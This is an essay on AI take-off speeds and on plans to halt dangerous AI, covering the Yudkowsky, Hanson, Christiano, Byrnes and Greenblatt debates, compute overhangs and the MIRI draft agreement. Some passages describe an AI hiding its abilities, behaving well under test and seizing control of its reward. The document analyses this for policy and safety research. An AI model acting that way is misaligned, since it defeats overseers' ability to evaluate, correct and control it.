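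After the second debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that whether a sudden take-off could happen depends on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a team discovers a very powerful insight and builds an AI that can find the next one sooner than all the other teams put together, that AI can rebuild itself and repeat the process. Within weeks, it could know more than everybody else combined. If each insight adds only a little, other teams will catch up before the lead grows.

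By a rough calculation, a team that does 1% of the world's AI research must become more than 99 times as productive to outpace everyone else combined. One enormous insight could do that, and so could ten that each raise productivity 1.6-fold, since 1.6¹⁰ is about 110. The ten would be enough only if other teams didn't copy any of them in the meantime, so the dispute is as much about how fast ideas spread as about how big they are.

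Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He pointed out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and that humans dominate chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson replied that there is little reason to think clever people's brains have a design feature that other people's lack. He thought humans came to dominate because language let them accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.

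Even if there is one key insight, the take-off could be gradual. *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out that researchers might understand intelligence long before they can afford the computing power to use what they know. A sudden jump could also happen without any deep discovery, if a minor change completed a design whose other parts were already in place.

### How the early predictions turned out

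Hanson and Yudkowsky made several side predictions that events have since tested. A blogger who scored them about 15 years later thought Hanson had done slightly better, though some readers thought Yudkowsky had.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising start? | no | yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will AI or copied human brains come first? | AI | copied brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky looks right |
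| Will AI projects share designs and improvements? | very little | more and more | mostly Hanson |
| Does progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | not much | yes | Hanson was right |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | mostly not | yes | disputed |

Each side of the last question has a good example. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without training on any human games, while language models are trained on as much human writing as their developers can collect.

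The result on computing power matters most for the take-off. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but the strongest systems since then have needed enormous clusters of chips. That is a reason to trust his judgment less, but it doesn't rule out a method that needs less computing power. Researchers may have needed so many chips only because they hadn't found the right algorithm. Yudkowsky has said much the same, which makes his claim very hard to test before someone finds that algorithm.

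### Christiano's case for a gradual take-off

In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a second long debate, this time with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander summarized it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten. By Christiano's test, a take-off is gradual if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy currently doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Christiano expected a gradual take-off. If he is right, people will live through several years of very fast growth before the most extreme changes. He gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

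Christiano's main reason is that if someone can build a useful machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one last year. When a field offers large profits, investors pay people to build the worse version. Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was AlphaGo, which played far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano thought few people had tried hard at Go before, and in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

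Yudkowsky doubted that smooth progress on some measure would look smooth to people living through it. Suppose a system's ability triples every year, starting at 0.1 on a scale where an average person scores 100. After six years it scores 73 and is perhaps a decent assistant. A year later it scores 219 and may be able to outthink everybody, although the growth rate never changed. Similarly, the loss of language models fell steadily for years, but nobody could have predicted from the curve at what loss a model would begin to write usable programs.

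Yudkowsky also gave reasons why growth might not show up in the economy first. Regulators could keep useful AI products off the market for years, and a system with dangerous goals might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a better measure if economic output is the wrong one, and said he would predict gradual progress on that too.

The two struggled to agree on a bet because their predictions are the same until the take-off begins. They settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than his opponent did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Alexander had said that a win should move people slightly toward Yudkowsky's view. It's hard to conclude more than that, since a steep but steady trend could also have produced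 the result.

At the time of the debate, Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's four-year doubling a 69% chance of coming first, about four points lower than before. In a small survey of readers, the median answer moved from the exact middle of the scale toward Yudkowsky's view.

### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Much of the 2021 debate was about human evolution. According to Alexander, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of nerve cells. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to science, cities and nuclear weapons. The second step took about 7 million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the 70 years since AI research began is about one year.

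Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for producing technology, so it could leave an easy improvement in reasoning unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to hire salespeople, then sees sales shoot up overnight when it finally does. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should make easy gains as they go instead of leaving many of them for later.

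Alexander found this convincing, and it works well for improvements to language models but less well for a new paradigm. In his 2026 article, he expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as language models keep improving. A method that is useless for its first ten years and excellent afterward could then go undeveloped, much as reasoning did in chimpanzees.

In his other argument, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron sets off 0.999 others on average, one neutron leads to a total of 1,000 and the reaction stops, but at 1.001 the reaction can grow without limit. Similarly, an AI slightly better than the last one at improving itself might behave completely differently. Christiano answered that before any AI is great at improving AI, others will be mediocre at it and will already have sped up research somewhat.

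The evidence since then has so far favored Christiano. AI systems now do a substantial part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Anthropic hasn't found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. But a reaction just below the threshold also looks calm, so we can't tell from this how near the threshold is.

### How often has technology jumped?

One way to judge between them is to count sudden jumps in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get as far. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. A jump is robust if it clearly departs from the past trend.

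*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, but most of these jumps depended on how one draws the earlier trend. The paper reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. It also reported five events that caused moderate, robust jumps and 48 more that caused some departure from a trend.

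The researchers mostly looked at technologies that somebody had suggested because they seemed to have jumped, so the ten events probably make jumps look more common than they are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate list of 50 technologies, 12 of which appeared to have had a big jump. If a third of those held up under closer study, about 4 in 50, or 8%, would have a large robust jump. Even this may be too high, according to the article.

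AI Impacts' definition of a jump is a poor fit for AI because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, and AI has been improving quickly. A technology that improves by 3% a year improves 19-fold in a century. By Epoch AI's best guess, the computing power needed for a given AI capability has been falling about 10-fold a year. A discovery that cut it 1,000-fold overnight would therefore equal only three years of progress, too little to count even as a moderate jump. So AI could have a dangerously sudden take-off without meeting the definition.

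A technology can also make a sudden jump without causing wider change. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 is on the list of ten because it was so much larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers and didn't transform sea travel.

Researchers also disagree about whether such counts apply to AI. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from a chance of about 5% and saw nothing about AI in particular that should change it much. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, thought we can learn almost nothing about a new kind of mind from the history of steam engines and telescopes. He compared relying on that history to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. In another conversation, with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that whether human-level reasoning can be achieved by an algorithm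 that needs little computing power is simply a fact about the world.

Both are partly right. Investors don't affect whether such an algorithm exists, but they do affect how many clumsy early versions people build before they find the good one. The historical record is mainly evidence about those early versions, and it suggests that they usually come first.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* is the most detailed recent case for a sudden take-off. He starts from his idea that the whole human cortex runs a single, fairly simple learning algorithm. A person operating an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours, without needing a redesigned brain. So if researchers found this algorithm, they wouldn't need a separate project to teach it each job, though economists often assume they would.

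Byrnes then argues that a brain-like system would look useless for most of its development. Language models start by imitating human writing, which quickly makes them useful but helps them less in going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess from random play. His human example is a group of deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language and created one. He thinks anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work.

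Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a rapid take-off based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's upper estimate of the calendar time is two years, in which a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work. His lower estimate is zero, because a single training run might go past both points.

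A sudden take-off requires fast training as well as quick research. Byrnes expects a system to go from knowing nothing to adult ability in a couple of weeks, on perhaps ten H100s. That many chips perform about 10²² operations in two weeks, which is at the bottom of the range calculated earlier for what a human brain does in thirty years. With the middle estimate of 10²⁴, the same run would take about three years. The developers could avoid that delay by renting a thousand chips, so the take-off could still be fast, but a very small group would find this harder.

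He doesn't need the system to improve itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of a take-off with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. *AI 2027* forecasts that recalcitrance will be high and will rise, but that AI researchers will add effort even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary effort would be enough. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps before its developers had released a product.

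The weakest part is the figure of 30 person-years, which Byrnes offers as a guess. The figure follows only if the system can do nothing useful until it has every essential part of the algorithm.

### Would worse versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, challenged this in the comments on the essay. He expects a take-off of six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. He expects this mainly because he thinks any new paradigm will first appear in an inefficient form that needs a great deal of computing power, and less because he is confident in language models. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

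He also doubts that researchers would find a method quickly just because its core is simple. He says the main ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed years to reach the current systems. Even Go programs took many years to improve from amateur to champion level.

From the training of AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much compute raised a Go program's skill by two to four standard deviations (about two thirds of players lie within one standard deviation of the average). Going from a skilled player to far above the best human is about 5.5 standard deviations, so it should take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top human experts. If that rate held for the whole distance, it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000,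 times as much compute.

He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He thinks a smaller sudden jump, worth at least two years of AI progress, is much more likely. He puts the chance of one at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence.

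Byrnes answered that he doesn't deny there will be worse versions, but he thinks they will be worse than language models, so nobody will care about them. Greenblatt had suggested that developers could make an early version useful sooner by also training it to imitate people. Byrnes thinks this would get in the way, because a system trained to imitate would start repeating things it didn't understand, whereas a thoughtful person would ask what they mean. Greenblatt replied that people learn a great deal from each other, and that developers only need some way of using human data, whatever they call it.

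Another commenter suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations. Because evolution works by small steps, each innovation should have been useful by itself, so researchers who found only some of them might get an expensive or mediocre AI. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the part that matters and that AI researchers already know the brain's other tricks. A different reader pointed out that evolution may have built the brain in a different order from the one researchers will follow. The researchers' partial versions might therefore not work, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until the last piece is in place.

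In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes says that people expect a long series of improvements because they believe language models had one. He calls this story somewhat misleading, and attributes what truth it has to language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. This weakens Greenblatt's appeal to the history of language models, but it isn't positive evidence that a brain-like system would need so little work.

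Byrnes also said early in 2026 that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can now do, but he still expects a different paradigm to overtake them. Greenblatt's view seems more likely, because other technologies so often start with clumsy early versions, and AI companies can afford to run very inefficient ones. But once a new method works at all, those companies could very quickly run it across their existing chips.

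### Chips waiting for a better method

Researchers call a stock of unused resources an overhang. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips, which it bought for language models, and somebody discovers an AI method that needs far less computation. The company could then run a huge number of copies of the new AI without first building more hardware.

The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that the new method can use all of that speed, and that the company switches every chip to it. It also assumes that training takes as many operations as running one copy at human speed for thirty years, and that the developers can divide the work perfectly among the chips. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

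| Operations per second for one copy | Copies at human speed | Time to train one system |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (1,000 times less efficient than the brain) | 100 | about 4 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 10¹⁵ (as efficient as the brain) | 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's guess) | 1 million | 17 minutes |

The shortest training times are unrealistic, because some learning has to happen in order. The number of copies is more reliable, and it shows why efficiency matters. In the first row, the company has a hundred new workers, too few to have much effect on the world. If better software then makes the method ten times as efficient each year, the company has 100,000 workers three years later. If the same thousandfold improvement takes three months, nobody else has time to react.

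Without the overhang, growth would be slower. A group that started with ten chips and expanded 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for computing budgets, would need about six and a half years to reach 100,000. With the chips already in place, a manager could make the same 10,000-fold increase in a few weeks. Greenblatt calculated a far smaller increase for Go, 30- to 300-fold.

However, a new method might not suit current chips. They are best at large, regular multiplications, and a brain-like system with sparse, changing connections could waste most of their speed. Copies of one system would also share its blind spots, and a million copies doing research wouldn't be a million times as fast as one if they all had to wait for the same experiment.

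Byrnes describes a second overhang, in knowledge. There are about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks researchers could quickly use them to fill in missing pieces once they understood the main idea. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely. The papers disagree about so much that it may be hard to tell which details matter, even after researchers understand the main idea.

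### Would a new paradigm start where language models stop?

Alexander expects a much smoother change. He argues that past paradigms became useful when the previous one could no longer turn extra computing power into better results. If language models reach such a limit, he expects progress to resume within months, from the same level and at the same rate. Forecasters could therefore extend the current trend even if language models are a dead end.

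He is probably right about the level of capability. Companies will switch when a new method becomes better than the old one, and at that moment the two are about equally good, almost by definition. His prediction about the rate of progress is much less certain. Suppose language models gain 10 points a year on some test and a new method gains 50. The new method passes them without any jump, but from then on progress is five times as fast.

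Whether this happens depends on what has been limiting the rate of progress. If the limit is the growth of computing power, a new method that already uses all the available chips can't scale up faster than the supply of chips grows. But a method discovered on ten chips could expand quickly onto the many others that already exist. Alexander expects existing data centers to speed up the use of a new paradigm, which makes it harder for him to argue that progress will continue at the old rate.

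### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The transformer is the best-documented example of such a change. Researchers published it in June 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Alexander attributes most of that gap to scaling up. Byrnes makes a similar point about the five years from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and adds that the industry also had to train many specialists.

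The figures for computing power support the idea that a new paradigm could be scaled up quickly. By Barnett's count, the experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 500,000 times as much. At the historical growth rate, an increase that large would take more than nine years. But 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would complete a training run as large as GPT-4's in less than a week.

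But scaling up explains only part of the delay. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later. Part of that time went into learning how to train a model on human feedback. A new method might also need discoveries like that, which more chips wouldn't provide. The transformer's history suggests that a method needing a similar amount of development would take two or three years to go from discovery to wide use.

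The transformer's history also suggests that people would notice a new paradigm improving. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were public long before ChatGPT, and anyone who followed the field could see the progress. Byrnes could reply that those models learned by imitation, so they were somewhat useful from the start. The transformer is reasonable evidence of how quickly companies can scale up a promising method, but not of how a method that is useless for most of its development would behave.

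### What people would see beforehand

| Forecaster | Expected first signs | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | rapid economic growth, with output doubling in four years | superintelligence without any such period |
| Greenblatt | expensive early versions on large clusters, perhaps combined with language models | a small team overtaking everyone with a few chips |
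| Alexander | language models stop improving, and companies try alternatives for some months | a new paradigm taking over while language models still improve |
| Yudkowsky | perhaps smooth curves on some measures, but little change in daily life | a long period in which AI transforms the economy gradually |
| Byrnes | obscure research with small demonstrations, and perhaps some use in robots | a brain-like system that does useful intellectual work for years without becoming superintelligent |

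The signs that Christiano, Greenblatt and Alexander expect would be easy to notice. Byrnes expects small demonstrations of brain-inspired methods, which several groups are already publishing. We would see the same demonstrations even if none of these methods ever worked, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how close a take-off is. A clearer sign would be a small system that learned many different tasks from scratch with about as much experience as a person needs. If Byrnes is right, such a system could appear less than two years before superintelligence, and perhaps only days before.

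## How do plans to halt dangerous AI deal with routes not yet found?

If Byrnes is right, people might recognize a brain-like system only days before it became superintelligent, too late to write a law about it. A rule that could stop such a system would have to be in force already and apply to a method that nobody has yet described. The main proposals restrict a technique, an input such as compute, a capability, or some combination of these.

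### Restricting a technique

In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues published *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* in *Science*. They asked governments to ban sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning algorithms designed to make plans and prefer the ones that best serve a goal over a long period. A reinforcement learning system that maximizes its reward over many months would count.

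Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent that pursues reward has an incentive to take control of whatever supplies that reward and to stop people from interfering. Testing can't rule this out, because the agent may recognize a test and behave well until it is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to seize control would itself be dangerous. They therefore want governments to control the resources for building these agents as well as the agents themselves.

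Their definition depends on what an algorithm selects for, not on the network's design, so it covers much more than a ban on the transformer would. It could cover a larger version of LeWorldModel, because that system plans toward a goal. It could also cover Silver's systems that learn from experience, or a brain-like system with its own goals. An emulated human brain is harder to classify, because it would make long-term plans even though nobody designed it to.

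"Long" is difficult to define. In reinforcement learning, γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%. But a step could be a hundredth of a second or a working day, so the same setting could make a system look ahead one second or five months. Language model developers already use reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as long.

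### Restricting an input

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed two hard limits on compute. No AI system could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including its training, and none could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach the speed limit, and a system running at that speed would use up its total allowance in 116 days. When Aguirre proposed these limits in 2025, no developer had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

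These limits don't depend on a description of the method, so they can cover routes not yet found. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP breaks the limit whether the developer is training a transformer or simulating evolution. But the limits don't stop a method that needs less compute than they allow. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a system as efficient as the brain could do the work of 100,000 people without exceeding the speed limit.

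Aguirre accepts that compute could become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or capability. His plan already does some of this by making developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems pay for any harm the systems cause, even if nobody was careless. That rule applies whatever computing technique a system uses, but it won't deter a developer who is confident that nothing will go wrong.

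*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes how companies under the compute caps could still sell narrow systems, such as speech recognizers, and general assistants that work under close human control. Aguirre predicts that companies would invest in improving smaller systems instead of building bigger ones. That would be good for the industry, but better small systems make a compute cap obsolete, so a cap that leaves research unrestricted could become ineffective sooner.

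The equipment for enforcing such caps is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable counters inside the chips and another four years to get them into wide use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

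Software can already recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari describes, it was right 95% of the time across ten network designs. But it has worked this well only where the chips' owners cooperated, and a new paradigm might produce a pattern unlike any of the ten.

### Restricting a capability

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would cover every route to superintelligence, including those nobody has thought of yet.

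Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to prove only that someone broke a measurable limit.

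### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025 at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft combines the three kinds of rule under a coalition led by the United States and China. The table shows its limits on training.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
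| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | ban |

Older models have a separate limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so governments can't take them back but may be able to prevent large modifications.

The main limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's and about a third of the computing DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would stop work that many companies now consider ordinary. Scher and colleagues set it low partly because better methods could reduce the computing that dangerous AI needs.

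To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision the agreement uses for counting. At 40% of full speed, 16 of them perform

16 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

They would need about five years (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic that runs twice as fast. Either way, few developers would want to wait that long for a model that would be out of date when finished.

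That calculation is reassuring only about methods that need 10²⁴ FLOP or more. By Carlsmith's range, thirty years of human brain activity amounts to 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same 16 chips anywhere from 18 days to 500 years. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would need about a year on one gaming card, which is less than six days on the 16 chips. That comes to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little for the developers to have to report it.

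### A list of what is allowed

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. This deals with unknown techniques better than a list of banned ones, because a new technique is illegal until officials accept it, rather than legal until they hear about it and ban it. Inspectors would read the training code before a run started, and any unfamiliar method they found would also be evidence of forbidden research.

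The list of permitted techniques doesn't help with training runs below 10²² FLOP, where inspectors wouldn't see the code. It could also miss improvements that come from combining approved parts differently. The Chinchilla rule, for example, only changed how developers divide compute between network size and training text. A list of permitted architectures and optimizers wouldn't have stopped that change, so inspectors would need to control the settings as well as the techniques.

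### Article VIII and other paradigms

Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose systems, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would classify each restricted activity as forbidden or allowed under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

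The article applies to machine learning and other AI paradigms. Scher and colleagues explain that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent something outside the legal definition and race ahead with it. They say governments might also have to restrict brain mapping, brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and older methods based on explicit rules.

Another concern is sudden improvement within machine learning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at 3-fold a year. If methods improve steadily, officials can lower the limits on computation each year, but a sudden jump might leave them no time to do so.

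The draft is less consistent about other paradigms than this reasoning requires. Article VIII includes them from the start, while the summary of the plan says the restrictions "may eventually expand" to them. The draft also defines a training run as adjusting the numbers in a neural network, so a program search without a network might not count as training, nor might an emulation whose connections come from a brain scan. The compute limits would then not clearly apply, and only Article VIII would cover the work. The definition assumes that AI will work like today's systems, though better wording could probably fix this.

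If officials learned of a dangerous new method, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the limits and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. That is very fast for an international organization, but someone would first have to notice the method. Scher and colleagues admit that other paradigms would probably need far less compute and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

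### Three possible futures

The table compares the four proposals in three cases. In the first, language models become steadily cheaper to train. In the second, someone finds a new paradigm that needs a lot of compute, and in the third, the new paradigm needs very little.

| Rule | Steady efficiency gains | New paradigm, much compute | New paradigm, little compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planners | still applies, but more people can build one | applies if the system plans toward long-term goals | applies on paper, but builders are hard to find |
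| Aguirre's compute caps | weaken each year | work if a dangerous system takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP | little or no effect |
| MIRI draft agreement | lasts longer if it slows research | limits and approved list both block training | depends on the research restrictions |
| Ban on superintelligence | still applies, but needs other rules to enforce it | still applies, and large projects are easy to find | applies on paper, but builders are hard to find |

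If the compute needed for dangerous AI falls steadily, the speed of research matters more than the exact limit. In the earlier example, a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Epoch AI's best guess is that the requirement falls 10-fold each year, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would last three years, and lowering it to 10²³ would add only one more. If Article VIII slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, a rate invented for illustration, the original limit would last 17 years. This difference shows why the MIRI paper calls research restrictions necessary. Aguirre's cap would give no protection in this example because it is set at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is already enough for the dangerous system.

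Compute limits work best against a new paradigm that needs large clusters. If training a dangerous system of the new type took 10²⁶ FLOP, it would exceed the MIRI limit a hundredfold, so the limit would prevent it even if nobody understood how the system worked. Aguirre's higher cap would allow it. Greenblatt expects the first versions of any new paradigm to use compute inefficiently. If he is right, the MIRI limits would probably stop those versions, but governments would still have to stop researchers from using small experiments to reduce the compute the method needs.

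If the new paradigm needs little compute, every rule in the table except Aguirre's caps still makes a dangerous system illegal, but officials would have few ways to find one. Only the research restrictions might prevent anyone from discovering the paradigm, so in this case the plans depend on whether those restrictions can work.

### Barnett's case for acting early

In his August 2026 paper, Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments without the option of restraining AI. He calls four of them reversible, including lobbying by AI companies, and six difficult to reverse. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including the arrival of a new paradigm. His rating of a new paradigm is plausible, because governments cannot make a published method secret again.

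He also points out that there may be no clear warning before it is too late. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore wants governments to act while they still can by locating chips, keeping chip production in a few factories, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and negotiating with rival countries. These measures would not halt anything yet, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

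Barnett is right that governments should prepare the controls on chips early if they might ever want them. But he co-wrote the MIRI draft and builds his analysis on it, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. His measures also address only part of the problem. If a new paradigm is almost impossible to reverse, that is a reason to prevent its discovery, and tracking chips would do little to prevent it. Reports on capabilities might give some warning, but only if the discoverer is a company that has to file them.

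One assumption in the draft may also be out of date. The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. A year later, by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. If models like this could help find a new paradigm, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for. Barnett considers that much harder than monitoring training, because a finished model can run on only a few chips.

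A new paradigm might make the distinction between training and ordinary use useless. Inspectors plan to tell the two apart partly by how much data the chips exchange, which works for current language models. But a brain-like system might keep learning for as long as it runs, so there would be no separate training run to prohibit.

### Can anyone police small-scale research?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that progress toward the next AI paradigm comes from researchers who experiment with tiny models and publish the results online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this research that discussing it is a waste of time. Once the paradigm is known, he expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, so knowing where the large data centers are would help governments only slightly.

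Scher and colleagues agree that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. But they think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could start by controlling funding and publication. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview these people and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

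This answer works better for language models than for a new paradigm, whose discoverer may never have worked at a leading company. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. But if progress toward a new paradigm depends on people publishing small results for others to build on, as Byrnes's description suggests, governments can interfere with it without finding every secret project. Even partly reducing the number of groups can delay a discovery by years, as the earlier example with 50 teams showed.

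Once a new route is discovered, the number of people able to build a dangerous system matters less than the number who try. Suppose 20,000 groups are able to, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying and succeeding in a given year. On average, about 20 would succeed each year, so at least one success is practically certain. If laws and social pressure cut each group's chance 100-fold, the average falls to 0.2 a year, and the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about three and a half years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that enforcement after the discovery might delay a dangerous system by a few years and would be very unlikely to delay it for decades, so a long halt would have to prevent the discovery itself.

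### Do campaigns against language models help their rivals?

Byrnes worries that campaigns against language models make work on replacements look safe. *Foom & Doom 1* says researchers already describe such work with reassuring words like "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks these researchers are mostly sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince both regulators and their colleagues.

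The call to ban superintelligence avoids this problem because it doesn't mention any technique, and Article VIII avoids most of it by covering every paradigm. But the draft also encourages research on specific applications, including robots for particular tasks, and Byrnes thinks the next paradigm might appear in robots before it looks important. A team could believe it was only building a better warehouse robot while it developed a general-purpose learning method. An official would have to recognize that the method was general, probably before its inventors did.

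### Would a pause leave too many chips waiting?

Another common objection is that a pause on training creates an overhang. Companies would keep their chips, and perhaps buy more, but could not use them for large training runs. When the pause ended or collapsed, they could make several years of progress at once.

Running at 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could leave the agreement and train a dangerous system before others had time to respond. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people could no longer use the chips to run today's models. But their draft lets the coalition limit the number of new chips each year, and it forbids research on better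 ones.

With those limits, the world would have fewer AI chips after a ten-year pause than after ten years without one. The objection is therefore stronger against plans that limit training but not chip production. Under Aguirre's caps, companies would still buy huge numbers of chips to train and run smaller models.

A pause would also make little difference to the danger from discovering a way to build dangerous AI with little compute. Byrnes expects that by the time someone makes this discovery, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. If so, this overhang of chips would exist with or without a pause, and it is more useful to ask whether a pause would delay the discovery.

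### What science would lose

Article VIII would bar people from publishing, teaching, funding or hosting forbidden research. That would be a drastic change for a field whose researchers routinely post their papers and programs online for anyone to use.

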